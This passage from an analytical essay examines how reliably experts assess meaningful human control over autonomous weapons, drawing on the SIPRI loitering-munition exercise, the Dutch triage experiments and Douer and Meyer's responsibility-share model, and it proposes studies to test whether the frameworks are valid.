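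Assessors may also judge the same condition differently. One might accept a training certificate as evidence that the officer understands the munition, while another wants her to predict its behaviour in a test. Finally, they may agree that she understands it poorly but disagree about how much that matters, so that one would reject the munition and the other would accept it with a smaller search area.

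Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy, so it helps to know how much each contributes. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, measured this for ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Researchers could adapt their method to indicators of human control, but their results are not evidence about weapons.

Overall agreement among six agencies' ratings of 924 companies was 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works for any number of raters. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

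To find out why the agencies differed, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and calculated each agency's average score in each category. They then used regression to estimate how much each category counted towards an agency's overall rating. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

- 38% came from scope, for example because one agency considered lobbying and another did not
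- 56% came from measurement, for example because one agency judged labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases
- 6% came from the weights that agencies gave to the categories

This kind of analysis requires assessors to record a score and the evidence for each condition, not just "pass" or "fail".

Researchers could also run an experiment in which pairs of assessors judge 40 weapons cases. Suppose pairs who define the system themselves disagree on 10 cases on average, new pairs who receive a fixed description of it disagree on 7, and other new pairs who receive both the description and fixed tests for each condition disagree on 3. The description would then have removed three disagreements and the tests four. Many of the remaining disagreements would probably be about how much each condition matters. Researchers would need several pairs at each stage because one unusually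 strict assessor could distort the result.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect". An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others, and this tendency explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Someone who distrusts autonomous weapons might similarly give a munition low scores on every condition. Having different people score different conditions would reduce this problem.

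### Where SIPRI's experts disagreed

In January 2024, SIPRI invited experts to Stockholm to assess two hypothetical loitering munitions. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, names 22 participants, including military lawyers, government advisers, academics, and staff from civil society groups and the ICRC.

Alpha-100 searches 20 square kilometres for tanks for up to two hours, and Beta-100 searches for armed soldiers in uniform for up to 20 minutes. Both are meant mainly for places where the operator has no radio link and can't stop an attack. SIPRI then varied the software, targets and surroundings. Participants had a form for marking each design as permissible, permissible with limits or off-limits, and for giving legal, ethical, operational or policy reasons. They had a second form for stating which control measures they would require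 in a particular mission.

| Case | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, with no civilians nearby | Most would tolerate the attack | Some wanted to allow only large, stationary and valuable targets, and a few objected to attacking crewed tanks |
| Pick-up trucks with gun turrets, where civilians might be present | Everyone wanted much stricter controls | More than half would never allow an autonomous weapon to attack such targets |
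| Soldiers in trenches | Supporters of this use also wanted strict limits on area and time | An even split on whether to allow it |
| Civilians who appear ready to fight, judged by weapon and posture | Everyone rejected this | A few might reconsider if the weapon responded only to actions such as shooting |
| 85% accuracy in recognising targets | An accuracy of 50% or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate | Many thought 85% was always too low, while others said it depended on the use |
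| Machine learning | Weapons should not keep learning after launch | About half also rejected software that had finished learning beforehand |
| No live supervision | Users must have reasonable control over the effects | Many wanted to be able to cancel until the last minute, while others thought the law did not require this |

All three sources of disagreement seem to have contributed. In the trench case, opponents doubted that Beta-100 could recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Supporters replied that the user makes that judgement when launching the weapon. The opponents were assessing what the munition could do, while the supporters were assessing the munition and its user together.

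The argument about 85% accuracy was partly about how to judge a condition. SIPRI's description didn't specify whether the errors were missed tanks or civilian vehicles misidentified as tanks. Some participants said they could accept a 15% failure rate if a failed munition would hit the ground without doing excessive harm. Someone who imagined it hitting buses would want a lower failure rate.

Machine learning raised Alpha-100's accuracy from 85% to 95% but made its behaviour harder to understand, and participants disagreed about how much that mattered. About half thought it ruled the weapon out, and the others thought tight limits on area and time could compensate.

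Bruun attributes much of the disagreement to people's starting points, including whether they think good results are enough or that the law also requires human judgement. Participants who raised ethical concerns were more likely to want outright bans, but they rarely explained those concerns in detail.

A kappa can't be calculated for the exercise because the published results use phrases such as "most" and "about half" instead of counts. If all 22 people had voted on the trench case and split 11 to 11, two people picked at random would have agreed 48% of the time. The participants discussed the cases together, so their views were not independent. SIPRI also chose them to represent a range of positions, so they probably disagreed more than colleagues in one ministry would. They were judging whether a weapon was permissible, a broader question than whether it was under human control.

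### An experiment on excessive harm

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the rule against excessive harm to civilians. One of their criteria was whether experts reached similar answers. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

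The experts did not agree, and Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Some frameworks for human control require an assessor to decide whether an officer judged the likely harm properly. If experts can't agree on how much harm is excessive, they may not agree on whether the officer misjudged it either.

Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute responds that people should focus on how an armed force reached its decision and how it investigated the harm afterwards. An assessor could more easily check whether the officer asked about the clinic beside the radar, who answered, and whether she considered waiting. But the officer could follow every step and still accept far too many deaths.

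### UNIDIR's scenarios

The compendium of scenarios by Persi Paoli and colleagues could supply cases for a proper study. Its 29 scenarios for a war between two invented states include an attack on a convoy and a strike on air defences in a city. Each scenario has variables, such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications, with favourable, adverse and uncertain versions. Researchers could change one variable at a time and see whether assessors started to disagree.

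Each government adds its own weapon and rules of engagement, so two governments using the same scenario may assess different systems. The user guide tells them to record everything they add or change. For a reliability study, the organisers would have to choose one weapon and one set of rules for everyone.

The scenarios have no official answers, so researchers could use them to find out whether assessors agree but not whether they are right.

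UNIDIR presented the project to delegates in March 2026 under the name "field manual". It then scheduled four workshops during the UN expert group's final session, from 31 August to 3 September. According to UNODA, each lasted 90 minutes and used different scenarios. The announcement describes discussions of legal questions, not independent scoring. The workshops could have shown delegates where they differed, but not how often they would have agreed if they had worked alone.

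To measure that, the organisers could ask 20 officials to score each condition separately before any discussion, and publish the counts without naming countries. The officials could then discuss the cases, score them again, and score a new set. If agreement rose on the new cases, the discussion had probably taught them something they could apply elsewhere. If it rose only on the old ones, they might have copied each other.

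### How to raise agreement, and the cost

Worked cases would probably help assessors reach the same result, because they show how to apply words such as "timely" and "adequately", which states read differently in the UN talks. For example, a guide could explain why ten seconds is enough to stop one weapon but not another. Somebody would first have to decide the answers, which is difficult when experts disagree about weapons already in service, such as Brimstone. If one side wrote the guide, assessors might also agree only because they had all been taught that side's opinion.

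Assessors would also agree more if they had the same evidence. A common file could specify the weapon's version, its test results, the mission and what the user knew. Listing missed targets and false matches separately in the file would prevent the confusion over SIPRI's 85%. But real reviewers collect much of their own evidence, and governments rarely publish their reviews. A study that gave every assessor the same file would therefore probably exaggerate how often reviewers in different countries agree.

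The third remedy is to ask narrower questions. Assessors may disagree about "Does the operator have enough information?", whereas "Did the operator receive a picture of the target at least 20 seconds before impact?" has a clear answer. But if the picture showed the radar and not the clinic beside it, every assessor would still answer "yes" and miss the most important fact.

In SIPRI's study, Bruun found that most participants saw a problem once more than one of three things was unpredictable: the weapon, the target or the surroundings. An assessor could be tempted to turn this into a simple rule that rejects any attack with two or more unpredictable elements. The rule would reject a munition that used machine learning to find converted trucks in an empty desert, because both the weapon and the target would count as unpredictable. But it would allow a munition with hand-written rules to attack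 a tank in a crowded market, where civilians would be in more danger, because only the surroundings would count as unpredictable.

Narrow questions are still worth asking, especially about facts such as whether an abort order worked in tests. Assessors should also answer a broad question about whether anything important is missing, and explain their answers in writing. They will probably agree less on that question, but deleting it to raise kappa (a measure of agreement between assessors) would hide the disagreement without resolving it. If one assessor mentions a clinic that the other nine left out, the reviewer needs to read that answer even if kappa is low.

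## Whether a passing system is really under human control

Even if assessors agree, a framework is valid only if the systems that pass give people more real influence over what gets attacked than the systems that fail. This influence is called substantive control, as opposed to control that exists only on paper. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for any weapons framework.

Testing whether a system that passes a framework is really under human control requires a separate measure of control, and experts disagree about what that measure should be. Three naval weapons discussed in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) illustrate the difficulty. The researchers, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, think humans must make every moral decision, although a machine may carry out a decision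 that humans have already made.

A guided torpedo carries out a decision that the crew made at launch. It is harder to say who decides when a mine explodes because it recognises the sound of a certain ship, or when an unmanned vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The TNO researchers concede that there is no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders. They also doubt that a simple checklist can show how to design for control, which they think emerges over time from the actions of many people and machines.

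Most experts could probably accept a more modest test, close to the Delft theory's tracking condition. Under this test, an attack should go differently if a person in charge has a good reason for it to. A few experiments have measured how much difference people make, but none used real weapons.

### The Dutch triage experiments

In 2021 the TNO group proposed three measures of control: whether people feel in control, whether the decisions follow official ethical guidelines, and whether they match the person's own moral values. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) explored the first measure with experienced ambulance nurses. In a simulated pandemic with too few beds for everyone, each nurse worked with a software agent to send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work, asked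 the nurses to think aloud, and interviewed them.

The nurses felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task but said afterwards that the explanations were useful. An assessor who only interviewed operators could therefore give a weapon credit for explanations that operators rarely use under pressure.

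Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) used all three measures in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. Their 21 participants had no medical background and played the role of a physician. Each assigned 16 patients under each of four arrangements:

- deciding alone
- deciding with the agent's advice
- dividing the patients between themselves and the agent
- instructing the agent beforehand and letting it decide about every patient

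The participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements, even though in the last one they could not affect any decision once the agent had started. Compliance with the guidelines, as judged by a medical expert, did differ. It was highest when the person and the agent divided the patients, followed by the arrangement with advice. It was lowest when people decided alone, though not significantly lower than when the agent decided everything. Felt control therefore didn't match compliance, although a study of 21 people could easily have missed a modest difference in felt control.

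Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure, because a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence. Their results also suggest that low compliance need not mean too little human control, since people complied least when they had no machine and made every decision themselves. Lack of practice may explain part of this, because everyone worked alone first.

Some participants also broke the guidelines on purpose. For instance, they sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone who might need it more. That was a considered human decision, but it would count against them for that patient.

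The third measure didn't work. The researchers asked participants how age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority, and found no connection between their answers and their decisions, even when people worked alone. The researchers suspect that they asked about values in an unsuitable way.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports another experiment, in which 72 people worked with an agent in simulated firefighting and the agent chose which decisions to leave to them. Meaningful human control was higher when the agent had less autonomy. But *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a student thesis, compared people given biased and unbiased advice in a triage task and found that they did not correct for the bias. The agent only supported their decisions, so the arrangement would meet a condition that a human must decide, yet the agent's bias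 still affected who got care.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how much a person adds to an outcome beyond what the machine has already determined. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply this to a weapon that classifies objects and recommends whether to attack them. The person's share is:

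share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the machine's recommendation, and Z is the outcome, either an attack or no attack. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome without knowing the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. If the operator always follows the machine, the recommendation determines the outcome and the operator's share is 0. If the outcome is unrelated to the recommendation, the operator's share is 1.

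For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

In a hypothetical example, a system recommends attacking half of the objects it finds, and an operator has to approve every attack. He overrules 2% of the recommendations to attack and none of the recommendations not to attack, so 49% of the objects are attacked.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
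|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome | H for p = 0.49 | 1.000 bits |
| Uncertainty after "attack" | H for p = 0.02 | 0.141 bits |
| Uncertainty after "don't attack" | He never overrules it | 0 bits |
| Average remaining uncertainty | 0.5 × 0.141 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.071 bits |
| Operator's share | 0.071 ÷ 1.000 | About 7% |

A human approves every attack, but the machine's recommendation almost completely determines what happens.

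A low share can also mean that the advice is good. Suppose the system examines 1,000 objects and recommends attacking 500 of them, and the operator stops 10 of those attacks. He may have caught the system's only 10 mistakes, or he may have picked 10 attacks at random and let the real mistakes through. His share is 7% either way. An operator who tossed a coin over each recommended attack would have a share of about 62%, although he would be exercising no judgment. An assessor therefore has to check whether the operator was right to overrule the machine, as well as how often he did so.

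In the model, a person's share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects. The share drops below 20% if the machine scores more than twice as high as the person on the model's scale of detection ability and both have the same priorities. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may formally have a major role but have very little effect.

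In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a factory product was defective, and a red or green light showed them a computer's classification. The lengths were harder to tell apart for half of the students. Every student made 100 decisions with a computer that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time.

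| Student's task | Computer | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except in the second row, where students with the hard task relied too little on the better computer. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, so more human influence made the results worse. A framework that correctly identified systems with more human influence could therefore favour some that make more mistakes. That would be a bigger problem for someone who wants human control mainly for safety than for someone who thinks a person should decide in any case.

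The students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their measured share, so their sense of control matched their behaviour much better than in the triage experiment, possibly because they learned after each decision whether they had been right. An officer who launches a loitering munition may never learn what it hit. The nurses' reaction to delayed consequences suggests that the officer's sense of control could also be a poor guide to her actual contribution.

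The basic model treats approving an attack and being able to veto one as equivalent, because the operator has the same information in both cases. In practice, the operator's role seems to matter. In an experiment with 400 participants, Saad and Meyer (2025, *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*) found that people tended to contribute less when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when the machine advised them. This supports frameworks that treat approval as stronger control than a veto.

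The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, presents it as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems. Armed forces could still calculate shares from records of recommendations and decisions. A share near zero would be a good reason to check whether the operator was agreeing with sound advice or had stopped paying attention.

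### What air defences suggest about accepted practice

Using accepted weapons such as Phalanx as examples of good control would not settle the disagreement, because some authors designed their criteria to fit those weapons. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) gives further reason to distrust accepted practice. It catalogues the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and analyses well-known failures, including the downing of an Iran Air airliner.

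In a summary of the report, Bode (2021) argues that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have gradually weakened meaningful human control in specific situations. Because these systems have human operators and many countries use them, they set precedents for what others accept as control. If this is right, a framework could match current practice perfectly and still pass systems whose operators have too little influence.

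The failures are good evidence that an operator's presence does not guarantee control. They are weaker evidence of how often operators fail, because an operator who correctly stops an attack on an airliner is unlikely to make the news. To show that control has declined over time, researchers would need to compare how operators used successive versions of the same system, using measures such as how many seconds they had to decide, what information they received from sources other than the machine, and how often they overruled it. Much of that data is probably secret.

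### Control before launch

Some writers reply that such studies look for control in the wrong place, because people can exercise it before launch, as the Delft theory also holds. The Modern War Institute asks about the weapon's developers and designers, and about the planner who authorised its use in a remote area. Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that the usual picture of a fully autonomous weapon has little to do with how armed forces plan and make decisions.

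There are also practical arguments for exercising control in advance. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system, such as a ship's missile defence, work less well. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that people have more time for moral deliberation before an attack. But they know less about the situation then, so it is typically best to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance and use real-time control for last-minute changes.

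Douer and Meyer's formula would not measure this earlier control. If a planner's limits determine what the machine recommends, the formula attributes her influence to the machine, so the operator's share could be 0 even when the weapon did exactly what the planner wanted.

Still, a plan doesn't prove that anyone exercised control through it. Evidence that planners adapt their settings to the situation would help. If 95 out of 100 missions used the manufacturer's default search time of two hours, in deserts and towns alike, planning probably added little control. Evidence that the settings affect the strikes would also help. Researchers could rerun recorded missions in a simulator with a smaller search area or a shorter search time and see whether the munition attacked different objects.

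Planners should also be able to foresee the results, and prediction tests could show whether they can. Investigators should be able to trace each important setting to someone who understood it. All this would be good evidence of control through planning, as long as the situation stayed roughly as the planner expected.

### A study that could test validity

Researchers could create 12 simulated weapon set-ups that differed in the information given to the operator, the time available to intervene, the search area and the machine's accuracy. Several assessors would apply the framework to each set-up without knowing how people had performed with that set-up. Comparing their judgements would help the researchers tell a bad framework from one that assessors applied inconsistently.

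Trained officers and operators would then carry out missions based on the paired scenes already suggested for testing tracking, one with a clinic beside the radar and one without. The pairs would be spread among many other missions so that participants wouldn't recognise them. In a separate session, with full information and no time pressure, they would say what they wanted the weapon to do in each case. Asking about specific cases would avoid relying on abstract questions about values, which failed in the triage experiment.

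For participants who wanted to spare the clinic but otherwise attack the radar, the researchers would compare how often the strike was called off in each version. They would also run the missions without an operator to find out what the machine did by itself. The figures in the table are invented.

| Set-up | Framework's verdict | Called off, clinic present | Called off, no clinic | Difference | Difference without an operator | Operator's influence |
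|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 0 points | 70 points |
| B | Pass | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| C | Pass | 90% | 5% | 85 points | 80 points | 5 points |
| D | Fail | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |

The framework is right about A, whose operators usually notice the clinic and stop the strike. It is wrong about B, whose operators call off half the strikes whether or not there is a clinic. Douer and Meyer's formula would give them a large share, but they have no useful influence. In C, the machine recognises most clinics by itself, so the operator adds little. D fails the framework's test, although its operators have more influence than those of B or C.

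The people who planned the mission may still control C. To find out, the researchers could tell half of the planners about the clinic before launch and see how much their settings changed the strikes. They should publish the results for operators and planners separately, because someone who thinks a person must choose each target would look only at the operators, while someone who accepts control through planning could count both.

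The number of set-ups matters as much as the number of missions. If three set-ups passed and three failed, all three that passed would rank above the three that failed by chance 1 time in 20. With six of each, that would happen 1 time in 924. Running thousands more missions on the same few set-ups would measure them more precisely but reveal little about other weapons.

The missions should also be realistic enough to produce the problems that worry critics. Operators might watch for two hours before anything happened, face several alerts at once, or lose their radio link. Most of the machine's recommendations should be correct, so that the study also tests whether operators trust it too much. Operators should often learn the result much later or never.

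Developers who know the checklist may comply with it in form only, so a separate team should design some of the set-ups to pass while giving people as little influence as possible. One set-up might have a working abort button but show the operator an image too narrow to include a nearby clinic.

If the passing set-ups did not give people more influence, the researchers could check which conditions had predicted influence. For example, the width of the picture might have mattered a great deal and the operator's training certificate hardly at all. The researchers could then revise the framework, but they would have to test the new version on different set-ups because they would have fitted it to the old ones.
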